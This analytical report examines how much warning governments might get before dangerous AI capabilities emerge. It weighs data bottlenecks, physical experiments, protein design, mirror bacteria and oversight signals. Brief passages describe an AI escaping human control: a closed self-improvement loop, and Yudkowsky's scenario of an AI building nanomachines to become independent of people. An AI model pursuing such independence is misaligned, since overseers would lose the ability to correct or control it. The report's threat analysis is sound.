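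A dangerous system could arrive with few public precursors. Cotra imagines companies that use AI mainly for AI and hardware research and release just enough products to keep investors interested. They don't perfect a personal assistant, since that would be much easier after the research has succeeded. When they do apply the resulting system to other work, it is far more flexible than anything the public has seen.

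Narayanan and Cotra disagree partly because they were asking different questions. Narayanan was thinking about when AI will have transformed the whole economy, which depends on when even the most cautious hospitals and law firms adopt it. Cotra was asking where the first explosive consequences will appear. Cotra's question is the relevant one for usable warning, because the warning period ends when the first dangerous capability appears, even if hospitals take much longer to adopt AI.

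### What each would accept as evidence

Narayanan named several observations that would count against the speed limit. One was a small team building an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. That would be "super convincing", because high costs don't last. Another was anyone developing a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, mostly in a laboratory. A general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would also have been a big shift. Narayanan would substantially reconsider if records from inside AI companies showed staff rapidly deferring to AI across broad areas of work, with AI systems leading teams, making procurement decisions and moving significant sums of money.

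Cotra was less specific, but treated transfer, or how well AI applies what it learns in one area to another, as the main test. Cotra described possibilities ranging from a single brilliant algorithm that someone could invent in a basement to AI that needs billions of data points for every job. Evidence that AI still needs large amounts of data for each job would be reassuring, since harms would then appear first in small forms. But Cotra had looked for a good measure of learning from few examples and found none. It is hard to confirm that a model doesn't already know what it is supposed to be learning. Researchers had tested whether a model could learn a new language from a phrasebook, but Cotra found the result unsatisfying because the model never became fluent.

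Cotra and Narayanan agreed that outsiders should be able to see how AI companies use their own systems. Cotra wanted results from internal productivity trials, usage logs and staff surveys. Narayanan strongly supported this, partly because it interferes with companies much less than restricting open-weight models would. These records would be useful whichever of them is right. If AI learns mostly in private, they may be the only early warning. If it learns mostly in public, they would confirm that with little burden on companies.

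### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to work out how much a lack of data could slow AI down. It distinguishes three kinds of shortage. A shortage of quantity means an AI company has too little of a kind of data it already has, such as coding exercises of a given difficulty. A shortage of quality means the data show the right skills performed too poorly. A shortage of coverage means the data leave out some skills altogether, as when a company has thousands of finished spreadsheets but no record of anyone building one.

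In this analysis, the sceptics' argument is strongest for the period before AI matches people at AI research. Code is abundant, but there are few records of good research taste, and what AI learns from practice tasks still seems to carry over only modestly to other work. Companies may therefore have to build training material for the research process one part at a time. They are at this stage now, and signs of automation are already visible, so delays here would give governance more warning.

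Forethought expects the amount of data to be only a minor constraint once an intelligence explosion begins. With better software, AI can reach the same level of ability using less computing power and less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

Training data that covers new inventions is harder to get. Forethought expects AI to match human researchers overall while still having much worse sample efficiency, meaning it needs far more data to master a new skill. Today's language models train on roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. They can work with the transformer, the network design they are built on, because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about it. When AI invents a replacement, nobody will have written about it yet. AI systems doing research could then fall below human level at using their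 own inventions, a problem Forethought calls the paradigm tax. They could write the missing tutorials themselves, but a handful of papers would not be enough, and models often learn less from AI-generated text than from human writing.

The quality of training data becomes a problem once AI passes the best human experts. Until then, a company can hire experts to provide examples. OpenAI, for instance, has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models for training. Beyond that level, AI has to produce demonstrations better than any it has seen, which takes a lot of time and computing power. Forethought thinks this is feasible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. It also notes that data in many fields are already close to the level of the best experts, so if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is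 probably small.

Forethought would be surprised if the need for real-world data more than doubled the length of an intelligence explosion. But it thinks better data may account for much of what forecasters measure as progress in algorithms. If so, forecasts that extend that trend, including Forethought's own, have been too aggressive. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes experiments to isolate the contribution of data, which would be more informative than further argument about the trend.

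### Does an equal handicap matter?

Forethought's main inference is that such difficulties delay an intelligence explosion but don't stop it from accelerating. Losing human data makes it harder to improve on human-level AI, but it makes the next step harder by about the same amount. Anyone who expected each step to take less time than the last should therefore still expect that.

Suppose AI would reach a dangerous capability in three stages, lasting 12, 6 and 3 months. Any of several kinds of handicap would stretch the first stage to 18 months, but their effects on the later stages would be very different.

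| Handicap | Stage 1 (months) | Stage 2 (months) | Stage 3 (months) | Total (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 21 |
| Every stage takes half as long again | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 31.5 |
| Every stage takes six months more | 18 | 12 | 9 | 39 |
| Stages take 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Stages take 1.5, 4.5 and 13.5 times as long | 18 | 27 | 40.5 | 85.5 |

Forethought is right if every stage takes 50% longer. The capability then arrives 10.5 months later, but each stage still takes half as long as the one before.

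But "the same amount" could also mean the same number of months. Forethought's own example uses percentages, which suit work that AI does itself, since a system that thinks twice as fast also writes its missing tutorials twice as fast, but not time spent waiting on the outside world. If every stage needs six months of fresh records from real workplaces, no stage can take less than six months, and the acceleration fades. The inference therefore also assumes that the explosion can run on data from inside the company. Forethought has a decent argument for this. The skill that AI needs at that point is AI research, and the company can see AI research go wrong every day.

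A growing handicap can stop the acceleration even if AI does all the work. Let t₁ and t₂ be the lengths of two successive stages without a handicap, and let h₁ and h₂ be the factors by which the handicap multiplies them. The later stage is shorter only if

(h₂/h₁) × (t₂/t₁) < 1

If each stage takes half as long as the one before, the multiplier would have to double at every stage to cancel the acceleration. But halving is a generous assumption. Eth and Davidson's figures for image recognition gave an r of 1.33, which means that each doubling of software quality takes about 84% as long as the one before. The multiplier would then have to grow by only 19% with each doubling to cancel the acceleration.

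Nobody has measured whether the handicap grows or shrinks over time. It might grow. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argues that each further task is becoming more expensive to solve. Forethought expects human experts to help with training data early in the explosion and to become obsolete later, so the handicap should rise at least once. A commenter on Forethought's newsletter also worried that research taste has to keep up as the field advances. If that takes human-level sample efficiency, the explosion can't start until AI has it. But the handicap could also shrink, because once AI learns efficiently enough to master an idea that nobody has written about, it has overcome most of the handicap for every later idea too.

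How much a delay helps an oversight body depends on where in the sequence it falls. If every stage takes 50% longer, the legislature that needs 16 months to notice a danger and act has 15.5 months to spare instead of 5, provided the clock starts at the beginning of the first stage. If the first observable signal comes only when that stage ends, the total lead time rises from 9 months to 13.5, and the legislature is still 2.5 months late. Adding a six-month wait to every stage instead would leave it 5 months to spare in this second case.

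### Learning every other job

An AI system that had become superhuman at AI research would still know little about most other work. Forethought expects it to learn quickly, because a learning method can transfer to new tasks even when the network it trained does not. A network trained on chess is no use at Go, but AlphaZero's learning method mastered both. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved for hunting on the savannah, yet people can use it to understand string theory. So a sample-efficient method developed on digital tasks would probably work on others, especially if the company had tested it on widely varied tasks, including a few from the real world.

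Forethought sees several routes to such a method, including better training algorithms, synthetic data and systems that learn as they work. It is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match people, but it expects some combination of these approaches to succeed.

The remaining data could then come in quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, the recordings would capture about 300 years of experience of that job within four months. Companies might refuse to share data that makes them competitive, so Forethought suggests exclusive deals in which the trained system works only for the company that supplied the data. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to automate most work within a year of the explosion.

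The 300 years of recordings add up to more than seven full careers, but each recording lasts only four months, which is too short to show how a two-year project turned out or whether a hiring decision was a mistake. The method would therefore work much better for jobs with quick results than for jobs with slow ones. Forethought acknowledges that skills specific to one role would take longer to learn, because AI would have to shadow the one person who has them.

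Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, makes the strongest recent case against these arguments. Reed argues that for most tasks the internet contains commentary and advice but no record of anyone doing the work, so even a sample-efficient AI would have no examples to learn from. Recording workers would fill part of that gap, but it would not supply data that exist only once customers, voters or opponents react to what the AI does. Reed also doubts that researchers sealed in a data centre could tell a good learning method from a bad one, and expects them to improve their scores on tests that no longer measure real ability. Reed's evidence is that software maintainers would reject many of the fixes that automatic graders accept, almost half of them on one well-known coding benchmark.

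Reed expects that even if every worker at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, a company would first need months of recordings, and the first attempt to use them would fail. Reed told Transformer that small delays like these would add up to several extra years.

Reed's objection is persuasive for running a large company or winning an election, but less so for hacking, where the work is digital and the attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack succeeded. Reed himself treats code as the exception, because the task itself consists of text. Forethought expects companies to train on cybersecurity tasks during an intelligence explosion, since those skills carry over to AI research. The need for real-world data therefore gives less warning of dangers that consist mostly of code than of those that depend on how people or markets respond.

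### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The evidence so far, most of it indirect, suggests that transfer from training environments to unfamiliar work is limited. Companies seem to be fixing weaknesses one at a time. Reed reports that at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, an engineer spends a week building an environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. Peter McIntyre, who runs a similar company, told Transformer that scarce human expertise limits production and that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop". If practice in one area readily improved performance in others, companies would have less reason to spend billions of dollars a year on data, though they might still do so if fixing weaknesses one at a time were the fastest way to improve the next product.

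Reliability has also improved slowly. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) reports tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, and a company could then safely use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time. The reliability measures covered this consistency, as well as how well agents handle small changes, whether they can detect their own failures, and how much damage those failures do.

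Narayanan described a project that tests research more directly by giving agents a few thousand dollars and an open-ended machine-learning problem. Human researchers have written a paper on the problem but not yet released it, so they can judge the agents' attempt and the agents can't copy the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading agents produced. The three see "a growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones.

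On the other hand, agents can now work for very long stretches. Google announced in May 2026 that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $917. In the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the instructions ran to many thousands of lines and that public examples of simple operating systems are easy to find. They still counted it as further evidence that agents can work almost alone on certain long tasks.

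None of these is a controlled experiment on transfer, which would require knowing exactly what the models were trained on. Poor results on open-ended research also don't show that AI progress is slow. METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before in the same year that reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

### How the speed-limit argument has changed

Narayanan and Kapoor now give more weight to the possibility that AI will improve itself in the laboratory. In July 2026 Narayanan said that their framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, breaks the pattern. He thought companies could achieve some form of it but denied that superintelligence or sudden economic change would follow, because the remaining obstacles, like physical trials, lie outside the laboratory.

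One question in the 2025 dialogue was what would happen if outsiders could see AI companies handing their work over to AI. Anthropic later published a chart showing how far it had automated its research tasks. Narayanan responded in September 2026 that even if every task were automated, people would still have to do the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify. This is consistent with the earlier position, which concerned deference across the whole company, but it sets a demanding standard for evidence. Narayanan also warned that a fully closed loop, with no people in it, could break human control, and argued that regulators would do better to target such loops than to set thresholds for computing power. Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani have since founded a nonprofit that plans to measure progress towards self-improvement, partly to provide early warning.

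Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about slow adoption is not meant to cover deliberate misuse. They wrote in May 2026 that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology before using it to cause harm. To guard against misuse, they rely on defences spread across society, which governments have so far been reluctant to fund.

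## How far physical experiments delay dangerous technology

Even attackers who adopt AI quickly still have to make a new pathogen or material and test whether it works. Faster thinking can't entirely eliminate the time these physical experiments take, so they are a good reason to expect some warning of dangers outside software. How much warning they add depends on the technology and on how much AI can shorten the laboratory work.

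### The design-build-test cycle

Engineers and experimental scientists usually work in rounds. They design something, build it, test it, and use the result to improve the next design. For example, a protein engineer chooses a sequence of amino acids, a laboratory makes the protein, and an instrument measures whether it sticks to its target.

AI helps most directly with design and with analysing the results, but faster analysis does not make cells grow faster. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* (August 2026) describes giving its model Claude a contract laboratory's raw files and a two-sentence prompt. Claude finished its analyses in 23 and 19 minutes, and they matched the laboratory's own.

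Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 40 of thinking and 60 of physical work. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 4 + 60 = 64 weeks. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would take 60 weeks, so AI can't make it more than about 1.7 times as fast (100/60) unless the physical work also gets shorter.

Better thinking can also reduce the physical work, because a better designer wastes fewer experiments. Say the 60 weeks consist of ten rounds of six weeks each. If AI needs only five rounds, and spends the same 4 weeks designing them more carefully, the project takes 4 + 30 = 34 weeks. In general, with D weeks of thinking and P weeks of physical work,

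T = D/s + P/q

where T is the total time, s is the speed-up in thinking, and q is the factor by which better designs and better laboratories cut the physical work.

The legislature in the earlier examples needs 16 months, or about 70 weeks, to notice a danger and act. If the first observable signal comes when the project starts, the legislature has this much usable warning:

| Change | Thinking (weeks) | Physical work (weeks) | Total (weeks) | Usable warning (weeks) |
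|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 60 | 100 | 30 |
| Thinking ten times as fast | 4 | 60 | 64 | −6 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 60 | 60 | −10 |
| Thinking ten times as fast, half the rounds | 4 | 30 | 34 | −36 |
| The same, and each round takes half as long | 4 | 15 | 19 | −51 |

Once thinking is ten times as fast, further gains in speed save at most 4 weeks, while halving the number of rounds of experiments saves 30 weeks. Forecasts of when a physical technology will arrive should therefore depend less on how fast AI thinks than on how many experiments it can avoid.

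### Fewer rounds, or faster ones

A laboratory can save time by running experiments in parallel, provided they don't depend on each other's results. With enough equipment, ten six-week experiments run in parallel take six weeks. If each one needs the result of the one before, the ten take 60 weeks, however much equipment the laboratory buys.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025) argues that abundant AI labour would make much better use of equipment. When experiments are the bottleneck, it is worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most useful ones and analysing their data. There would also be strong incentives to run more experiments, at first by moving people into laboratory work under AI managers and later by using robots.

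Protein design offers some early evidence on how many experiments AI can avoid. In 2026 Anthropic had Claude design binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* explains that designing a binder from scratch has historically taken months per target. Claude worked by itself with existing open-source design tools. In one version of the test, it had 48 hours and up to 12,500 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips. According to a summary by the vendor Enterprise DNA (2026), laboratory tests confirmed that 354 of its 1,320 designs worked, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets.

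That is a success rate of about 27%, compared with a typical 10% to 15%. At the typical rate, a laboratory would need 1.8 to 2.7 times as many tests for each working binder, so the reduction is close to the halving in the example above. The work wouldn't necessarily take half the time, though, because laboratories test many designs in the same round. A higher success rate saves weeks only if it makes another round unnecessary. It may have done so for 14 of the 15 targets, if the only goal was a protein that binds. A drug also has to be safe and stay in the body long enough to work.

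Automation can shorten each round of experiments. Adaptyv, the company that released the laboratory data with Anthropic, has built machines that make and test proteins from digital sequences. Human designers and AI agents can submit sequences online. Adaptyv says its machines run the same experiments many times faster and cheaper than scientists with pipettes, which is plausible for a standard test that customers order repeatedly. But an unfamiliar experiment may need new equipment first, and automation doesn't speed up a slow chemical reaction.

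In some fields, simulation can replace physical experiments altogether. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, estimates how long several advances would have taken without AI. Between 1994 and 2016, accuracy on the hardest proteins in a structure-prediction contest rose from about 14% to 32%. At that rate, it would have taken until the 2070s to match AlphaFold. An AI weather model ran 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation, a speedup that faster computers alone would not have delivered until 2045. Researchers had been finding about 2,500 stable inorganic compounds a year, so they would have needed 160 years to find the nearly 400,000 that AI added.

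These comparisons make physical bottlenecks look weaker than they are. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and the weather model learned from decades of weather records. AI got far more out of old experiments than anyone had expected, but people had to do those experiments first. This dependence on existing data is one argument for controls on biological data. The 400,000 compounds are stable according to calculations, but a chemist who wants to use one still has to work out how to make it.

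### Fields ranked by their need for experiments

| Field | What it takes to test an idea | Delay from physical experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and cryptography | A computer that checks a proof or runs an algorithm | None |
| Software attacks | A copy of the target software, and sometimes access to the real system | Little |
| Biology and materials | Making the thing and measuring it, usually over several rounds | Much |
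| Medicines | Trials in people | Very much |

At the top of the table, researchers can succeed even if almost all their attempts fail. Generous and colleagues imagine half a dozen mathematicians looking for a faster way to factor large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects much of the world's encrypted data. The team might cost around a million dollars a year and, if very efficient, produce one promising idea in that time. AI agents can generate and test a thousand new factoring algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all will be useless, but one success is enough, and a computer can identify it immediately.

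Anthropic also reports that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where results can be checked fairly quickly. By August, AI agents were solving several problems each month from those left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, some of which had been open for decades. AI systems also found new weaknesses in cryptography in 2026. For discoveries like these, physical experiments give an oversight body no extra warning.

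Software attacks need slightly more real-world testing. An attacker can practise on a copy of a program as often as necessary, but the real network may have an unusual configuration, and defenders may notice a failed attempt. Attacks on industrial machinery are harder to rehearse because the machinery may behave differently from any model of it. These obstacles might add days or weeks to preparing a particular attack, but they add little to the time AI needs to become good at hacking in general.

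*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* ranks fields similarly, with the largest speedups in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and the smallest in drug development and high-energy particle physics. Yet it concludes that AI will more likely than not produce a century of technological progress within a decade. Its main reply to the objection about experiments is that overall progress is an average across fields, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century's worth even if medicine stood still.

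This reply works for progress as a whole, but an oversight body can learn little from it about any particular danger. A century of progress in mathematics could break a great deal of encryption without bringing a new pathogen any closer. The paper also allows for experiments by assuming that a century of progress would take ten times more AI research effort than a simple model implies, or a 10,000-fold increase in total. That looks easy to meet, since the paper's conservative scenario has effort growing ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers. But if labour can't fully replace experiments, no increase in labour would be enough. The same problem arose with experiment compute, where a negative p capped the pace of research.

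### An enzyme system and a drug

Two cases from 2026 show the delay in practice. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system lies next to an array of repeated DNA that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial immune system behind modern gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) says the company's scientists gave only high-level direction. Constantin's *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (2026) says an agent spotted the repeats by eye.

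As that headline indicates, nobody knew what the enzymes did. That was still true in early October, two weeks after the announcement, when Hunt (2026) covered the story for CNN in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. To find out, biologists have to make the enzymes, expose them to likely targets and see what happens. Finding out what CRISPR did took 20 years. Researchers noticed its repeats in 1987 and demonstrated what they were for only in 2007, although much of that delay came from a lack of interest and of DNA data rather than from slow experiments.

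The controversy concerned how much of the discovery was Claude's. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Rodríguez Mestre, an expert at the University of Copenhagen, said that a team there had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work. Rodríguez Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations. If Rodríguez Mestre is right about the guidance, 21 hours understates the thinking that went into the discovery, but the remaining experiments are just as slow.

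Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has come much further. The disease scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico used AI to identify the protein to target and to design the molecule. Its chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters that the company's fastest projects took 9 to 18 months to go from nothing to a drug candidate, "but after that, you're moving with the speed of traffic" (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

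Insilico identified the target for its drug at the end of 2019. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient in the final stage of trials had received a dose, and the lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. The company's schedule puts approval in September 2030, nearly 11 years after it identified the target. Even if AI-assisted discovery took 18 months of that time, making it instant would shorten the total by only about 14%.

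However, biology accounts for only about one of the remaining four years. The trial needs 320 patients, and Insilico plans to spend 26 months enrolling them at about 50 hospitals and clinics. Each patient then takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The analysis, application and regulator's decision fill most of the last year. With more sites, better recruitment and a quicker regulator, a similar trial might take half as long, but each patient would still need a year of treatment.

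Someone building a weapon would skip nearly all of this, because they need no placebo group or approval. The 11 years that a medicine takes are therefore a poor guide to how long a dangerous biological technology takes. However, skipping the trials would leave the attacker with an untested weapon, which may not work.

### Epoch AI's method

The delay varies so much that it makes sense to estimate it separately for each technology. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that hardly anyone does this. People have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but much less about how difficult it would be to build the technologies they expect from it. Cotra, for example, expects superhuman AI to develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two.

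Epoch AI proposes a method with three steps:

1. Choose a technology and define it concretely.
2. Make explicit assumptions about the AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they run, and what machines they can control.
3. Estimate how long they would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Analysts can then change the assumptions to see which ones matter. If having a hundred times as many AI workers barely changes the answer, the limit is something other than the number of workers.

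Epoch AI responds to the objection that this has already been done by arguing that most earlier work either measures economic growth, which may be little help in predicting when a particular weapon will arrive, or relies on loose comparisons with nature, such as fruit flies whose numbers double within days. The nearest precedent is exploratory engineering, in which researchers work out a detailed and physically plausible route to a future technology, as Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg did for self-copying space probes. But such studies rarely specify what AI would contribute. Epoch AI knows of only one public example that does, Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that robots could build. Binder found that the system's capacity could double in a matter of weeks.

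Epoch AI answers the objection that the future is too uncertain for such estimates to be useful by pointing to two successes. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket got to space. Arthur C. Clarke described how three satellites could relay signals around the world, about 19 years before satellites did so. Epoch AI admits that it picked successes and that the failures might look much worse. Both men also worked with well-understood physics, and no equation for cells is as dependable as Tsiolkovsky's for rockets. Epoch AI also says the method is better at showing that a route exists than at predicting when someone will complete it, which is what an oversight body needs to know.

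A further objection is that we can't model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Epoch AI suggests starting with an easier case, a billion AI systems that are each as good as the best human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter systems could too. If they couldn't, the analysis would at least show which extra abilities matter.

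That is a reasonable way to find a date by which a technology could arrive. But the earliest possible date matters more for usable warning, and a smarter system might find a shortcut that the billion experts would miss. To rule out an early arrival, an analyst has to find steps that take a minimum amount of time however intelligent the designer is. The long-running argument about nanotechnology is largely about whether such steps exist.

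### Nanotechnology with almost no trial and error

Molecular nanotechnology would consist of tiny machines built from precisely arranged molecules, and some of these machines might be able to copy themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligent AI, has argued since the 2000s that such an AI could develop this technology very quickly. The AI would design proteins that assemble into a crude first machine, have ordinary laboratories make the proteins, and use the machine to build better ones. In this scenario, the AI could become independent of people without a long research programme that they could notice first.

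Critics reply that intelligence can't substitute for missing data. An experienced engineer can design a circuit board that works the first time, because manufacturers have already tested every component on it. No comparable parts exist for nanomachines. Somebody would have to make the molecules, watch how they fail and try again, probably for years and in first-rate laboratories.

An alternative to physical experiments is to simulate the molecules. Physicists know the relevant laws, but solving the equations exactly is infeasible for complicated systems. With K points along each of the three dimensions of space, an exact description of N electrons requires about K^(3N) numbers. For a small piece of salt crystal with 28 electrons and only 10 points in each dimension, that is 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

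Chemists don't have to solve the equations exactly, however. They use approximations, and the computing these need grows far more slowly, often with about the cube of the number of electrons, so doubling the size of the system takes roughly eight times as much. The dispute is over whether these methods are accurate enough, since their errors can be larger than the energy differences that decide whether a design works. AI may well find better methods. A designer can also choose molecules that are unusually easy to predict, simulate those parts in detail, and then treat them as simple components, much as circuit designers ignore the physics inside each transistor.

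Both sides cite protein folding. Yudkowsky points out that in 2008 people told him even a superintelligence was incredibly unlikely to solve it, and AlphaFold, which is far short of superintelligence, later did. That is a good reason not to assume a problem needs experiments just because people have always used them. But AlphaFold learned from a vast collection of measured structures, and no such collection exists for artificial nanomachines. Knowing a protein's shape also doesn't tell you everything it will do.

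Claude's binders give a rough sense of how much a little trial and error helps. Suppose a machine has ten parts, each part works with a probability of 27%, and the failures are independent. A single untested design would work about once in 500,000 attempts. If a laboratory instead makes 20 versions of each part and tests them all at once, it has about a 98% chance of finding at least one good version of every part.

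The calculation's assumptions favor the AI. Failures are unlikely to be independent, since Claude found no working binder for one target. Fitting parts together creates further problems, and a moving part is much harder to design than a protein that sticks to something. Even so, one well-planned round of experiments is far better than none. The critics are probably right that a superintelligence couldn't build nanotechnology without testing anything, but if one or two large rounds were enough, the need for testing would give an oversight body only a few weeks of warning. The strongest reason to expect testing to take years is that each round may reveal problems that nobody could have known to test for in the round before.

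### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria are a more concrete case, because biologists have already considered how they might be built. Many of the molecules of life, including proteins and DNA, can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to stop it, and the viruses and microbes that limit the spread of ordinary bacteria might not attack it. In December 2024, Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* that such an organism could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants across much of the world. The group, some of whom had previously worked towards creating mirror cells, recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence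 emerged that they would be safe.

The group judged that the technology was at least a decade away and would need large investments and major technical advances. In 2024 nobody had built a living, reproducing cell entirely from non-living parts, even with ordinary molecules. Nobody had made a complete mirror-image version of the machinery cells use to produce proteins, either. Chemists could make some mirror-image molecules, but a whole organism would need a great many of them working together.

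In the first step of Epoch AI's method, we define the technology as a mirror bacterium that can feed and reproduce without help. In the second, we assume that AI matches the best human experts, thinks ten times as fast, and can use today's laboratories. The third step depends mostly on the share of the decade that would be spent thinking, which nobody has measured. The table starts from ten years and applies the arithmetic from the beginning of this section.

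| Share of the decade spent thinking | Thinking ten times as fast (years) | Physical work also halved (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 | 4.2 |
| 40% | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| 60% | 4.6 | 2.6 |

These are illustrations rather than forecasts. "At least a decade" is a minimum, so the true starting figure could be much higher, particularly if funders and laboratories follow the group's advice to stay away. But the estimate dates from before general-purpose AI agents could design working proteins in two days, and one that accounted for AI would presumably be shorter. It probably shouldn't be as short as the progress in protein design suggests, because designing one protein is a familiar problem with a standard test, while getting a complete cell to live is an unsolved problem in which every failed attempt has many possible causes.

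If a legislature needs 16 months to act and notices when the work starts, the shortest figure in the table, 2.6 years, still leaves it more than a year to spare. This is considerably better than its position on software, but only as long as the physical work stays slow.

### Can AI replace laboratory skill?

Many governments worry about novices doing laboratory work, as well as competent people or machines. Novices struggle with practical skills such as holding samples at the right temperature, avoiding contamination, and recognising when something has gone wrong. Written instructions leave out much of this. AI could shorten the years it takes to learn these skills, which would put a dangerous technology within reach of more people even if the technology didn't arrive any sooner.

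The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial that the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 and published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had up to eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks related to virus research. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. Four people (5.2%) in the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the other group, so AI made no detectable difference to the main result.

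So few people finished that the trial could have detected only a very large benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, although a gap that size could still be chance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. AI could therefore have slightly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

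AI helps novices much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models answered biology problems about four times as accurately as those without. Anyone who judged the danger from such tests alone would have expected a much bigger effect than Active Site found in its laboratory.

The models in the laboratory trial are now more than a year old, and newer ones may be better at diagnosing a failed experiment from a photograph or a description. Novices may also need less manual skill in future if laboratories like Adaptyv's accept designs over the internet and use machines to do the pipetting. It would then matter much more which orders those laboratories accept.

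## Which signals the limits give

The limits that delay a dangerous capability can also give warning of it. A project that can't continue without more chips, data or experiments has to obtain them, and a supplier, an employee or an official may notice. A laboratory that makes proteins to order, for example, can see what its customers are designing.

A limit can also give warning when it stops holding research back. Suppose an AI company has been paying thousands of experts to show its systems how to do their jobs, and the payments stop. The company may have given up. But if its systems keep improving, they probably no longer need the experts, which is a more important warning than any single purchase. An oversight body that tracks only spending can't tell these cases apart, so it has to compare the research's inputs with its results.

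A small example of this occurred in 2025. Toner and colleagues describe an employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand training environments, far more than one person could have built by hand. These may have been much cruder than the environments made at Mechanize, where an engineer spends a week on one that corrects a single failure. But if AI tools can make good environments, companies will buy fewer from suppliers, and outsiders will learn less from the suppliers' order books.

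### Leading and lagging signals

A leading signal appears before the change it tracks, and a lagging signal appears after it. Toner and colleagues expect capability tests to lead, because AI can do a task before companies rely on it. Information from inside companies reflects real use but may lag. Staffing could lag especially far behind, since a company might sideline its researchers long before it changes its hiring or firing.

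A signal that arrives too late to warn of one change can still give early warning of another. If a company lays off research engineers because AI has taken over their work, the automation has already happened, but the layoffs may still come well before the automated research produces something dangerous.

Purchases often give early warning, even though the information comes from inside a company, because a company buys chips or data before it does the work. But purchases reflect what its managers expect, which can be wrong. A company that overrates its AI agents will give them too many chips, and an outsider who trusts the company's judgement will raise a false alarm.

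### The signals compared

The table gives rough judgements about timing, which would vary from project to project.

| Signal | Who can see it | How early it comes | Other explanations | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More chips for experiments, especially ones that AI designs | The company, and any auditors it admits | Months before a better model | A new training method, or weak customer demand | The company keeps the figures secret |
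| Bulk data collection | Workers, customers, privacy regulators | Months before training ends | An ordinary product | AI learns from less data |
| Purchases of expert demonstrations | Suppliers and the experts | Months before training ends | A product for that profession | AI makes its own training material |
| New pathogen datasets | Funders and research institutions | Before collection, if rules require notice | Vaccine research | Existing data are enough |
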